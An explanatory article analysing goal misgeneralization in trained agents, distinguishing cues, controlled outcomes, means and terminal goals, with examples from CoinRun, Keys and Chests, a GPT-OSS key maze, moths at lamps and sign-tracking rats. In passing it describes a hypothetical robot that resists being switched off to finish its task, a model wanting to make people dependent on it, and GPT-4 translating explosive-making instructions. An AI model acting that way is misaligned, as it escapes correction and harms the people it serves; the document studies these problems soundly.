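# When reliance on a correlated feature amounts to pursuing a proxy goal

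## The problem: an agent that depends on the wrong feature

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, and a training algorithm makes actions that led to more reward more likely. Agents trained this way often come to depend on something that merely accompanied the reward during training. When the two later stop occurring together, the agent may still act skilfully but earn no reward. Researchers usually call this goal misgeneralization, which means competent behaviour in new situations directed at a goal other than the one training rewarded. The name assumes that the agent has a goal and that an observer can tell which one it is, and both are harder to establish than they appear from the experiments.

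### CoinRun

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this problem. The best known uses CoinRun, a simple two-dimensional video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Touching the coin earns a reward of 10 and ends the level, and nothing else earns a reward. Software generates the levels automatically, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a few sequences of moves. The researchers trained their agent on 100,000 levels, all of which had the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

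They then put the coin in random reachable places and tested the agent without further training. It still avoided the hazards, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. It sometimes collected the coin. Because a coin in the agent's path is hard to miss, the researchers worked out how often an agent that could not see coins would touch one by accident. Their agent missed the coin less often than such an agent would, so the coin may have had a weak influence on its behavior. Overall, they interpreted the agent as having learned to "move right" rather than to move to the coin.

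The researchers also trained new agents, varying how often the coin was placed at random during training. Randomizing its position in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result. These agents met the exceptions while learning, and nobody corrected the original agent, so the 2% figure is useful for avoiding the problem but is weak evidence about what the original agent had learned.

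A policy is the rule by which an agent turns what it observes into actions. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, write it as a function from each state of the environment to a probability distribution over actions. In CoinRun, the policy is a neural network that takes the current image of the game and outputs a probability for each available move. It keeps no memory of earlier images. The reward shapes the network during training but is not an input to it, and the network runs without the reward afterwards.

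The training distribution is the range of situations used in training and how often each occurs. Here, the platforms and enemies vary widely, but the coin is always in the same place. A correlated feature is a property of the environment that accompanied reward in training but did not earn it. Two examples are the right-hand end of the level and the wall beside the coin. Langosco and colleagues separately tested the agent with a wall it could pass through, and favored the explanation that it had learned to move right.

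The coin was always at the right-hand end in training, so a policy that reliably reached one reliably reached the other, and the reward could not favour either. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the general case, in which two settings of a network's parameters both perform well on the training data but differ on the test data. Which one training produces depends on the biases of the learning method and on chance, such as the network's random starting values.

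### Four claims in one description

"It learned the goal of going right" is a natural thing to say about the CoinRun agent. People who say it may be making any of four claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. The agent's behaviour correlates with the feature. It tends to end up at the right-hand end.
2. The agent's behaviour depends on the feature. Change the feature, hold the rest fixed, and the actions change. This is what *reliance* means here.
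3. The agent acts so as to bring the feature about. It makes the moves it makes because they lead to its being at the right-hand end.
4. The agent does this for the feature's own sake, and not for anything the feature indicates or causes.

Observation alone can show that an agent's behavior correlates with a feature, but during training this correlation is almost no evidence that the agent depends on that feature. For example, an agent that seeks coins also finishes every training level on the right, because the coin is always there.

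Showing that a model relies on a feature takes an intervention, and Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report an unusually clean one in *Spurious Tool Use*. They trained a language model to answer factual questions and mathematics problems using two tools, a web search and a Python interpreter. To every factual question in training they attached a meaningless tag that looked like a label from a web index. They then gave the model mathematics problems, for which searching the web is no use, each in two versions that differed only in the tag. On one set of problems, the model searched in 0.9% of cases without the tag and 40.1% with it, so the tag caused the increase. A model trained without tags searched in 0.1% of cases without the tag and 1.5% with it.

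The model relied on the tag, but getting tags was clearly not its goal. The experimenters put the tag in the prompt, and nothing in the results suggests that the model was trying to get more tags. It used the tag as a *cue*, a feature an agent uses as information about where something else is or what to do. So the second claim can be true while the third is false.

By this standard, the CoinRun test is less direct than it seems. Langosco and colleagues moved the coin and the behaviour stayed much the same, which is good evidence that it depended little on the coin. We still have to infer what it did depend on. A policy that moves right whenever nothing blocks the way, and jumps when something does, would produce the same runs without relying on anything at the end of the level.

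Importance maps, which mark the regions of the screen that influence a network's decision, do not reliably settle the question either. In the video game Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and the opponent's paddle is programmed to follow the ball with a small delay. The heights of the ball and that paddle have a correlation above 99%. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, made the opponent's paddle invisible while it went on playing, and their trained agents fell to the level of random play. The importance maps had highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would hope. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, conclude that only altering the environment exposes this kind of reliance explicitly.

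Delfosse and colleagues call the Pong result "goal misalignment", meaning that the agent optimizes a side-goal that matched the intended one in training. Blüml and colleagues instead say that the agent uses the opponent's paddle to estimate the height of the ball. On that account, the agent's goal may be correct, but its source of information is bad. Hiding the paddle would produce the same collapse if the agent's goal were to stay level with it. The experiment therefore shows that the agent relies on the paddle but doesn't show which description is right, so calling the result a side-goal adds a claim that the experiment doesn't support.

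To show that an agent acts to bring about an outcome, one has to change the route to that outcome and see whether the agent adjusts its actions to still reach it. CoinRun already provides some of this evidence, because the agent reaches the end of levels with many different layouts. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also scored its agents on a suspected substitute goal that was never used in training, to make sure that low reward came from pursuing the substitute and not from incompetence. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, with one object in the maze at a time, and then offered them two objects at once. They gave each object a single score per agent. Although nothing in the training had required such orderly choices, the scores correctly predicted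 which object an agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs left out of the fitting.

Results like these make it reasonable to describe behaviour as directed at an outcome. But the agent may still be using the feature as a cue, because an agent that goes to a place for what it expects to find there will arrive as reliably as one that simply wants to be there. Telling the two apart requires a test in which the feature stops indicating anything and the agent can detect the change.

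The last step is to distinguish means from ends. A *means* is an outcome the agent brings about because it helps to cause a further outcome; an *end*, or terminal goal, is an outcome the agent seeks for its own sake. Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant trying to please her should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for a healthier ice cream in the second. To tell whether an outcome is a means or an end, one has to break the link between it and the further outcome it helps to cause, then check whether the agent still pursues it.

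Even then, the result can be ambiguous. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent moving around a grid picked up a key in 17% of runs although there was no door to open. The agent may have been treating the key as worth having in itself, or it may equally have been acting on a general expectation that keys are useful.

A *proxy goal* is a goal that coincided with the intended goal in training but differs from it elsewhere. People who attribute a proxy goal to an agent claim at least that it acts to bring about the correlated feature, and usually that it does so for the feature's own sake. Shah and colleagues use a weaker sense, which requires only that the behaviour can be viewed as performing a task well. The agent need not have an inner representation of a goal or any "desire" to pursue it.

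### The lamp and the charger

CoinRun is an awkward case for telling a cue from a goal, because it is unclear whether the agent has any concept of coins. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, but let the agent hand control to an expert whenever its choice of action became uncertain. The agent rarely did this when it met a coin in the middle of a level, and did it most often at the far right wall. One of their interpretations is that the agent realizes at the wall that there is no coin to find. If that were right, the right-hand end would be a cue and the coin would still be the goal.

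Their later results point the other way. They trained a second network to decide when to call the expert. When this network worked from the raw image, it called for help 11.4% of the time with a coin present and never without one. When it worked from the first agent's internal features, it called less often with a coin present (6.1%) than without (13.4%), and seemed to respond to ledges instead. Trinh and colleagues take this to suggest that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. If so, the agent could hardly be looking for a coin. It may be uncertain at the wall because training levels ended as soon as it got there, so it had no practice in what to do next.

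The possibilities are easier to distinguish in a simpler, imaginary case. A robot starts in the middle of a corridor, and a lamp is equally likely to hang at the left or right end. The robot's task is to reach a charger, which it can see only from close by. During training, the charger is always under the lamp. In testing, the lamp and the charger are placed independently, so they are at opposite ends in half the trials.

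Learning to go to the lamp is sensible even for a robot whose only goal is to reach the charger. Let *d* be the distance from the middle of the corridor to either end. In training, a robot that follows the lamp walks *d* every time. A robot that ignores the lamp and picks an end at random walks *d* when it picks correctly and 3*d* when it has to turn back, for an average of 2*d*. Following the lamp therefore halves the average walk. In testing it saves nothing, because a robot that goes to the lamp first and turns back when it finds no charger also averages 2*d*.

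Suppose the trained robot heads towards the lamp in every test. If it turns round when we move the lamp to the other end of the corridor and change nothing else, it relies on the lamp. Its first few steps are enough to show this. But it may be using the lamp as a cue to the charger, or its goal may be to get under the lamp, and its walk down the corridor would look the same in both cases. The lamp would be a means only in a different set-up, for example if the charger worked only while the lamp was lit and the robot switched the lamp on in order to charge.

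### Why the difference matters

With a better sensor, the robot could see the charger from the middle of the corridor. If it had been using the lamp as a cue for finding the charger, it would now walk to the charger wherever the lamp hangs, provided it can use the new information. If its goal is to be under the lamp, knowing where the charger is would not change where it goes, and a sensor that detects lamps from further away would only make it better at getting to them.

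*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay written at the AI company Goodfire, makes the same argument about more capable systems. A model might learn from its training data the false rule that answers to logarithm problems almost always begin with the digit 2. Sooner or later, a calculation that depends on such an answer goes wrong, and a capable model traces the error and stops trusting the rule. A model might also learn a desire to make people psychologically dependent on it. It may notice the desire, but no calculation fails because of it, and whether the model tries to get rid of it depends on what else the model wants. The argument rests on imagined cases, not an experiment, but it explains why Langosco and colleagues regard the capable pursuit of a wrong objective as potentially more dangerous than incompetence, because such an agent can use all its abilities to reach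 bad outcomes.

However, an agent can correct its reliance on a cue only if it can detect that the cue has failed and can get what it is after in some other way. The CoinRun network is poorly equipped to do either because its parameters are fixed and it has no memory of the previous image, and the Pong agents kept losing.

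## Using a feature as information and acting to bring it about

The robot could use the sight of the lamp to choose its direction, or it could walk in order to get under the lamp. A causal diagram of the decision shows the difference, because information comes before an action and outcomes come after it.

### Information links and control incentives

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) defines both roles exactly, using causal influence diagrams. In these diagrams, variables are joined by arrows that never form a loop, and an arrow means that changing the variable at its tail can directly change the variable at its head. One variable is the agent's decision, others are utilities, and the rest describe the environment. An optimal policy maximizes the expected total of the utilities. An arrow into the decision is called an *information link*, and the agent can observe the variable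 at its tail when it decides.

A policy *responds* to a variable if, in at least one situation, setting the variable to a different value would change the decision. If every optimal policy responds to a variable, that variable has a *response incentive*. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and their high school. In their example, race influences which school a student attends, the school influences the student's education and therefore the grades, and gender affects none of these. The predictor can have a response incentive on race, which it never observes, because race affects the school and the school is useful information, but it has no such incentive on gender, which it does observe. A diagram allows a response incentive on a variable if a chain of arrows still leads from the variable to the decision after one deletes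 the information links that add nothing useful to the other observations.

An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable if, under every optimal policy, giving that variable the value it would have had under some other decision would change the expected utility. The change carries through to whatever the variable affects in the diagram, while everything else stays the same. A diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to a utility.

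For example, a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks may have an incentive to change the user's opinions, because posts affect opinions and opinions affect clicks. The designers could instead reward it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. The posts might still change the user's opinions, but the system would gain nothing from changing them. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) shows that the same pattern of arrows in a causal diagram determines which outcomes an agent can intend.

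### Two diagrams for the robot

A diagram of the robot's decision needs two variables for the lamp. The first is *the lamp's location*, which is fixed before the robot moves and which the robot cannot change. The second is *whether the robot is at the lamp*, which depends on the lamp's location and on which way the robot walks. "The robot relies on the lamp" could refer to either variable.

Suppose first that the robot's goal is to reach the charger. In training, the experimenter picks an end of the corridor, and this choice has arrows to the lamp's position and the charger's position. An information link runs from the lamp's position to the robot's decision. The decision and the charger's position both have arrows to whether the robot is at the charger, which has an arrow to utility. The decision and the lamp's position both have arrows to whether the robot is at the lamp, which has no outgoing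 arrows.

Now suppose the robot's goal is to be under the lamp. Only one arrow in the diagram changes, because utility now depends on being at the lamp instead of at the charger.

To check the difference with numbers, let the utility be 1 if the robot finds its target at the first end it walks to, and 0 otherwise. The lamp and the charger are both on the left, so the robot walks left and gets 1 in either diagram. Now suppose the robot still walks left, but "being at the lamp" takes the value it would have had if the robot had walked right, which is false. The utility stays at 1 in the charger diagram, because the robot is still at the charger, but falls to 0 in the lamp diagram. Only the lamp diagram therefore has an instrumental control incentive on being at the lamp. The charger-seeking robot also ends up under the lamp in every training trial, but only as a side effect.

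However, both diagrams have a response incentive on the lamp's position. A robot that is trying to get under the lamp needs to know where it is at least as much as a robot that uses the lamp to find a charger. So if the robot turns round when we move the lamp, it could have either goal. We would learn no more by removing the lamp, covering it or changing its colour, because these also change what the robot observes when it decides.

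The same applies to a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, excluding trials in which it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. This is good evidence that colour guides the agent more than shape does, but much weaker evidence that the agent acts in order to reach yellow things, because it could equally be using colour to recognise something else.

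The definitions also have limits when we apply them to trained agents. They cover a single decision, so we have to treat the robot's walk as one choice of direction. They assume we know which variables affect which, and they don't measure how strong an incentive is. Most importantly, they describe the optimal policies for a utility we already know. The designers of the robot's task wrote down a utility that depends on the charger, so their diagram contains no incentive to be at the lamp, even though a robot whose goal was the lamp would also have scored perfectly in training.

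A learned response can also outlast the incentive that produced it. In testing, the lamp's position carries no information about the charger, so an optimal policy doesn't have to respond to the lamp. A robot with fixed parameters may follow the lamp anyway. An incentive diagram is therefore useful for stating what each hypothesis about the robot implies, but we need experiments to choose between them.

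### Disturbing the suspected goal

One can find out whether an agent acts to bring about an outcome by disturbing the outcome and seeing whether the agent restores it. William Powers turned this idea into a test in *Feedback: Beyond Behaviorism* (1973). He modelled behaviour as the output of control systems, which sense a quantity, compare it with a reference value and act to reduce the difference. They therefore counteract anything that pushes the quantity away from that value.

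To run the test, the experimenter guesses which quantity the system controls, applies a small disturbance, and calculates how much the quantity would change if the system did nothing. If the observed change is much smaller than the calculated one, the system is probably controlling the quantity. If not, the experimenter revises the guess and tries again, looking for the description of the quantity that minimizes the ratio of observed to calculated change.

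Powers's first example is a soldier standing at attention with one arm straight down. A sideways force of one kilogram would lift a limp arm to about 30 degrees, but the soldier's arm moves by about one degree. The soldier is evidently controlling the arm's position. Then someone orders the soldier to point at a passing helicopter. The arm still resists a brief push, but over several seconds it drifts upward and sideways. The angle between the arm and the line of sight to the helicopter now stays constant. We can confirm this by radioing the pilot to fly somewhere else and seeing that the arm follows. The soldier still controls the arm's position, but in order to point. An agent can therefore pass the test for an outcome that is only a means to something else.

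Powers discusses the obvious objection that what looks like the pursuit of an outcome is a large collection of learned reactions. A rat trained to press a lever when a light comes on will move right if it is to the left of the lever, and left if it is to the right. Behaviourists explained this by supposing that extra cues in the rat's surroundings each adjust its response appropriately. Powers replied that the cues would have to steer tiring muscles very precisely, that nobody had ever identified them all, and that they could not explain success in a new situation, where the animal had had no chance to learn them.

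The point about new situations is the most important one for trained agents. When an agent corrects for a familiar disturbance, it may only be repeating a reaction that training rewarded. The CoinRun agent, for example, trained on so many levels that it could have learned a suitable reaction to almost anything it was likely to see. The test is more convincing if the disturbance is unlike anything in training.

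The choice of disturbance also matters because dragging the robot back from the lamp would not show whether it is trying to reach the lamp or the charger. This takes it further from both, so it should walk back in either case. A better experiment is to wait until the robot is charging under the lamp and then slide the lamp to the other end of the corridor. If the robot did nothing, its distance from the lamp would rise from zero to 2*d*. If it controls its distance from the lamp, it will leave the charger and go after the lamp, but if it used the lamp to find the charger, it will stay where it is because it no longer needs the lamp.

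If the robot stays put, though, that doesn't quite prove the lamp was only a cue. Powers thought that control systems normally maintain a state, and that much of what looks like working towards a goal is just slow correction. But in reinforcement learning, a training run often ends as soon as the agent arrives somewhere. An agent trained this way may have learned to reach a place without learning to stay there or return to it, so it could fail a test that requires either.

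### Why insects circle lamps

Moths gather at lamps, so people say that they seek light. Fabian, Sondhi and colleagues (2024), in *Why flying insects gather at artificial light*, recorded the flights in enough detail to test this. They used paired high-speed cameras to make 477 videos of insects from ten orders at two field stations in Costa Rica. In the laboratory, they attached small frames with reflective markers to moths and dragonflies and let them fly around a light in a tent two metres across. The markers showed each insect's path and which way its back faced.

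In the laboratory, the four main species mostly flew at right angles to the light, with their backs tilted towards it. The insects rarely flew straight at it. The researchers scored the tilt from −1 (directly away from the light) to 1 (directly towards it), and the four species averaged between 0.79 and 0.84. One of the dragonfly species scored only 0.17 in the dark. In the field, some insects circled the lamp, some climbed away from it until they stalled, and some flipped upside down above it and dived into the ground.

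Fabian and colleagues attribute all three patterns to the *dorsal light response*, a reflex by which an insect keeps its back to the brightest part of its surroundings. Before artificial light, that was nearly always the sky, so the reflex kept insects upright. A lamp to one side makes the insect tilt its back towards the lamp. Its wings push it roughly in the direction its back faces, so the tilt also turns it towards the lamp, and it keeps circling.

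They tested this explanation by changing where the light came from. When they shone a lamp down onto a white sheet on the ground, insects flying over the sheet turned over and crashed. When they shone a lamp up at a sheet stretched overhead, insects flew along beneath it without climbing to the lamp or clustering around it. Near an exposed lamp, the typical insect's path was 3.21 times as long as the straight line between its start and end, compared with 1.21 times under the overhead sheet.

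The researchers also simulated 300 flights with randomly chosen settings. The reflex was enough to keep most of the simulated insects near the lamp, and without it they flew away at a median of 1.85 metres per second.

An older theory holds that insects mistake the lamp for the moon and steer by it. If so, an insect should keep the lamp on the same side of its body. Fabian and colleagues switched between two lamps while wild insects were circling, and 37 of their videos show an insect starting to circle the new lamp. In 25 of these, the insect reversed direction, which put the lamp on its other side.

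In Powers's terms, these insects seem to control the angle between their backs and the brightest light. They do not seem to control their distance from it, because then the overhead sheet should have attracted them. The light acts as a cue to which way is up, and staying near the lamp is a side effect. "Moths seek light" is a reasonably good description of where the insects end up, but it gives the wrong prediction when the light comes from above.

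The evidence is strongest at close range. Fabian and colleagues did not test whether lamps attract insects from far away, and they suggest that other mechanisms may operate at that distance. They cite an earlier experiment in which only two of 50 moths released 85 metres from a lamp ended their flight at it. This suggests that lamps mostly trap insects that are already passing. Even at close range, vinegar flies and three oleander hawkmoths flew normally over ultraviolet light, although lamps do trap oleander hawkmoths in the wild.

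Other experiments complicate the explanation. In *Pulsed artificial light at night alters moth flight behaviour*, Fabusova, Gaston and Troscianko (2024) released moths from pots about a metre from a lamp that came on for ten seconds. In the dark, 86% of moths flew upwards, compared with an average of 37% after a pulse of light. Some of the others flew into the lamp, and some zigzagged, often immediately. The pots pointed at the lamp, which may have made flights into it more likely, but the immediate zigzagging is harder to explain if the reflex first steers the insect towards the light. Fabusova and colleagues could not tell whether the moths were temporarily blinded or had tilted the wrong way.

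Light can also guide insects over longer distances without attracting them. In *Skyglow-Induced Luminance Gradients Influence Orientation in a Migratory Moth* (2025), fall armyworm moths consistently headed towards the darker part of their view. Researchers have not settled on one explanation of flight to light for all insects. *Citizen science reveals temporally structured insect attraction and mitigation efficacy* (2026) still calls it a riddle and suggests that the answer may differ between species. The dorsal light response is the best-supported explanation of what many insects do within a few metres of a lamp.

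### The wall the agent could pass through

Langosco and colleagues ran a test close to Powers's on the CoinRun agent. They made the end wall permeable to find out whether the agent had learned to go to it. An agent trying to be at the wall should have stopped there, or come back after passing through. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through to the other side and kept going.

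This is good evidence that the agent was not controlling its distance from the wall. As with the robot, though, it may have kept going only because training gave it no practice in staying or coming back. That would explain the result without assuming that the wall, or any other place, was its goal.

"Move right" is an odd goal, because no state of the game completes it. Langosco and colleagues explain in a footnote that they use "goal" to mean goal-directed behaviour in general, not only reaching particular states. Their formal definition allows any reward that depends on a state, an action and the next state, so it covers a reward for each step to the right. An agent could keep earning that reward as long as it had room to move right. Powers's account doesn't require a destination either, because a control system could keep its speed, rather than its position, at a reference value.

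The lack of an end state is therefore not a serious problem. It is harder to establish that the agent acts *in order to* get further right, and not merely from a habit of pressing right and jumping over obstacles. If the only way forward in a level began with a long detour left, an agent acting to get further right would take the detour if it could work out the route, while an agent with the habit would stay pressed against the obstacle. The permeable wall doesn't distinguish the two, because the path through it was open and led right.

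In the same experiment, Langosco and colleagues also studied the *critic*, the part of the training method that estimates from an image of the game how much reward is still to come. Training uses these estimates to adjust the *actor*, the policy that chooses the moves. The researchers compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Importance maps for the critic nevertheless highlighted the coin as well as the wall.

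In the levels with a permeable wall, the critic's estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, but the actor moved the agent straight past it. Langosco and colleagues describe the critic as having the proxy goal of moving to the wall and the actor as having a different one, moving right.

The critic probably doesn't have a goal. It predicts reward, and in training a wall at the end of the level was a strong sign that reward was coming, so we would expect a critic that uses the wall as a cue to give a high estimate there. Its estimates also have no effect on the actor's moves after training. Saying that the critic "values" the wall means that it predicts reward there, which is different from tending to seek the wall.

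A system can therefore value something without seeking it, at least if "valuing" means assigning a high estimate of future reward. This happened in the CoinRun agent because the two components learned different things and nothing kept them consistent during the test. Someone who looked only at the critic would have expected the agent to stay by the wall. That would have been a reasonable prediction for an agent that instead chose each move by comparing the critic's estimates for the places it could reach, since it would have stopped at the wall or turned back after passing through it.

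## Wanted as a means or for its own sake

An agent can seek something without wanting it for its own sake. People choose to sit in a dentist's waiting room, for example, only because they want to see the dentist. Calling the right-hand end of a level an agent's proxy goal usually implies that the agent would go there even if doing so led to nothing else.

### Which outcomes an agent intends

Ward and colleagues define exactly what it means to act in order to bring something about. An agent that takes action *a* intends an outcome *o* if another action, *a′*, would be just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to cause *o* too. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He would still start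 the fire if something else were going to destroy the car, so the loss of the car is a side effect, even though he knew it would happen.

Let *U*(*a*) be the expected utility of *a*, and let *U*(*a′* | *o*) be the expected utility of *a′* when *o* is certain to happen. The agent intends *o* if it has an alternative *a′* for which *U*(*a′*) < *U*(*a*) but *U*(*a′* | *o*) ≥ *U*(*a*). The full definition also covers outcomes that give the agent sufficient reason only in combination, and outcomes that it intends only in some circumstances.

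Suppose the lamp and the charger are both at the left end of the corridor and the robot walks left. Its utility is again 1 if it finds its target at the first end it tries, and 0 otherwise. For a robot that wants to charge, walking right is worth 0. If we guarantee that walking right would also take it to a charger, the value rises to 1, so the robot intends to reach the charger. If we guarantee only that walking right would take it to a lamp, the value stays at 0, so being under the lamp is a side effect. For a robot that wants to be under the lamp, the two results are reversed. These conclusions match those from control incentives.

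When a lit lamp is useful for charging, the definition no longer shows whether the robot wants the lamp lit as a means or for its own sake. Suppose the charger works only while the lamp is lit, and the robot presses a switch to light the lamp before going to charge. Going straight to the charger would be worth 0, but it would be worth 1 if the lamp were certain to be lit anyway, so the robot intends to light the lamp. It also intends to charge, because going straight there would be worth 1 if it were certain to end up charged anyway. A robot that wants the lamp lit and has no interest in charging would also have no reason to press the switch if the lamp were certain to be lit. Both robots therefore count as intending to light the lamp, though only the second wants it lit for its own sake.

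Ward and colleagues wanted their definition of intention to include outcomes that an agent wants only as a means. They hold that a robot that sets out to fetch coffee also intends to get the beans, run the espresso machine and stop anyone switching it off before it has finished. This is sensible, because a robot's resistance to being switched off can matter a great deal, whatever its reason. But it means that showing an outcome is intended does not show that it is a terminal goal.

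One of their demonstrations with the language model GPT-4 makes the same point. They told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana", and added that the user would say it only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first tried to get the user to say "monkey", and once the user did, it moved on to "banana". By the definition, it intended both. But without the extra rule, GPT-4 started hinting at a banana straight away, which shows that "monkey" was only a means.

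Ward and colleagues also give a version of the definition for observers who don't know what the agent wants. The observer makes an outcome certain and sees whether the agent changes its behaviour. In CoinRun, the agent still ran to the end of the level when the coin was directly in front of it, so they conclude that it did not intend to get the coin. The method assumes that the agent adapts when it no longer needs to act, so an agent that never adapts would appear to intend nothing.

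The definition also assumes that the observer has changed only the outcome. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had meant to teach the user to make explosives. As one alternative, Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the extra sentence mentioned C-4.

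### Taking away the usefulness

In the switch example, we could break the link between the lamp and charging by rewiring the charger to work in the dark, and let the robot find this out. If lighting the lamp was only a means to charging, the robot should stop pressing the switch.

If the robot keeps pressing, it may want the lamp lit for its own sake, but it may also be pressing out of habit. A habit, in this sense, is an action that a situation triggers whatever the action now brings about. Making the lamp's usefulness disappear cannot tell an end from a habit, but combining it with Ward and colleagues' guarantee can:

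| Why the robot presses the switch | The lamp will be lit anyway | The charger no longer needs the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| It wants to charge | Stops pressing | Stops pressing |
| It wants the lamp lit | Stops pressing | Keeps pressing |
| It has a habit of pressing | Keeps pressing | Keeps pressing |

As with cues, these predictions hold only if the robot can tell that something has changed. The robot may also want the lamp lit partly for its own sake and partly in order to charge. In that case, rewiring the charger should make it less willing to go out of its way to reach the switch, but not completely unwilling.

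### More keys than chests

In an experiment called Keys and Chests, Langosco and colleagues came close to making a means useless. Their agent moved around mazes containing keys and locked chests. It picked up keys by touching them and used up one key for each chest it opened, and it earned a reward only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

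In the test mazes, the agent routinely detoured to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it headed for the top right corner of the screen, where the game displays the keys the agent already holds, and spent the rest of the episode trying to collect those while chests remained unopened. Langosco and colleagues describe the agent as having learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

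Given the training, other explanations for this are just as likely as the apparent one, that a means has turned into an end. An agent can open no more chests than there are keys, and each opening uses up one key and one chest. In a training maze with three keys and six chests, the chests therefore outnumber the keys by three from start to finish, and every key lets the agent open one more chest. Because no key was ever useless in training, an agent that always went for keys would have earned as much as one that compared the keys with the chests and stopped when it had enough.

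In a test maze with six keys and three chests, the fourth key is worth nothing. An agent that wants keys for their own sake will collect it anyway. So will an agent that heads for keys out of habit, and so will one that collects keys to open chests but has never learned that there can be too many. The last agent cannot learn this during the test either, because the network's parameters are fixed.

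The agent's trips to the corner of the screen are more informative. An agent that wants to have keys should lose interest in the ones it already has, just as a robot that wants the lamp lit should leave the switch alone when the lamp is on. This agent went after pictures of its own keys, which is closer to what we would expect from a habit of approaching anything that looks like a key. Such a habit accounts for everything the agent did. The agent may instead have wanted as many keys as possible, but that explanation needs the extra assumption that it mistook the pictures for new keys, an understandable error for a network that sees only the current image.

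### A key with no door

OpenAI's open-weight language model GPT-OSS-20B has a better chance of identifying a key as useless. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, it moved through small mazes one step at a time. Its input included the whole maze as a grid of text and instructions explaining the letters for the key and the door.

When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. It can clearly use a key as a means. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model picked up the key in 17% of runs, as mentioned earlier, and still reached the goal in 98.9% of them.

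They also report a figure of 75% for the key's influence on the agent, but the text and the table define it differently. According to the text, the agent left the optimal path and moved towards the key in 75% of cases, which seems to mean 75% of runs. In the table, the figure is the share of non-optimal moves that went towards the key.

The other numbers fit only the table's description. On average, 2.8% of the moves in a run were non-optimal, which is fewer than one move per run, since runs lasted at most 30 moves. The share of optimal moves also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 11.1 percentage points, as we would expect if most runs had no mistakes and a few had many. So the key seems to have had no visible effect on most runs.

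Even the 75% should be compared with chance. Every step on a grid like this takes the agent either closer to a given square or further from it, so roughly half of all mistaken steps would go towards the key by accident. The pull towards the key is probably real, but weaker than the 75% suggests.

In a third maze, the model could choose between two equally short paths, one of which had a useless key on it. It picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. The researchers also ran the maze without a key, but they do not report how often the model took the same path then, so some of the 67.3% may reflect a preference for that side of the maze. The success rate was 71.4% with the key and 75.5% without it. With about 100 runs of each, the difference is about four runs and could easily be chance.

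Overall, the model seldom collected a useless key when it had to go out of its way, but often did when it didn't have to. That fits both earlier explanations, a weak desire for keys and a general expectation that they are useful. The researchers suspect that the model learned to associate games with collecting keys from reading about the many games in which people do so, and that the instructions do not fully suppress this association.

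However, "association" competes with the other explanations less than it seems to. It explains where the key's pull came from, and an association from old games could have left the model with a habit, an expectation or a desire. The researchers also looked inside the network for its map of the maze and its planned moves, but these would not show what, if anything, it wanted the key for. The experiment shows that a useless key influences the model a little, but it is too early to say that the model wants keys.

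### Rats that go to the lever

Psychologists have studied the same problem in animals for decades. In a common experiment, a lever slides out of the wall of a rat's chamber for eight seconds, and food arrives in a nearby cup when the lever retracts. The lever always predicts food, but touching it has no effect on whether the food comes. Many rats still run to the lever and press, sniff or bite it, which psychologists call *sign-tracking*. Others go to the cup and wait, which is called *goal-tracking*. The "goal" here is the place where the food arrives.

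Meyer, Lovic and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience*, combined data on 1,878 rats from such experiments. They scored each rat from −1 (only the cup) to +1 (only the lever), based on how often, how reliably and how quickly it went to each. By the fourth and fifth days of training, the rats had separated into two groups, with some in between. Both kinds of rat learn equally well that the lever predicts food, according to a review by Heck, Quertemont and Anselme (2026), *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*, so better learning does not explain why some rats go to the lever.

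Meyer and colleagues list three marks of a cue that has become wanted, and not merely informative:

- The cue attracts attention, and the animal approaches it.
- The animal will work to get the cue, and will even learn a new action to do so.
- The cue stirs the animal into seeking the reward that goes with it.

Sign-trackers show all three marks more strongly than goal-trackers. Working for the cue is the most relevant here, because it shows that the animal can act to bring about the cue itself. But it does not show that the animal wants the cue for its own sake. People work for banknotes, which also have the other two marks, yet few want them for their own sake.

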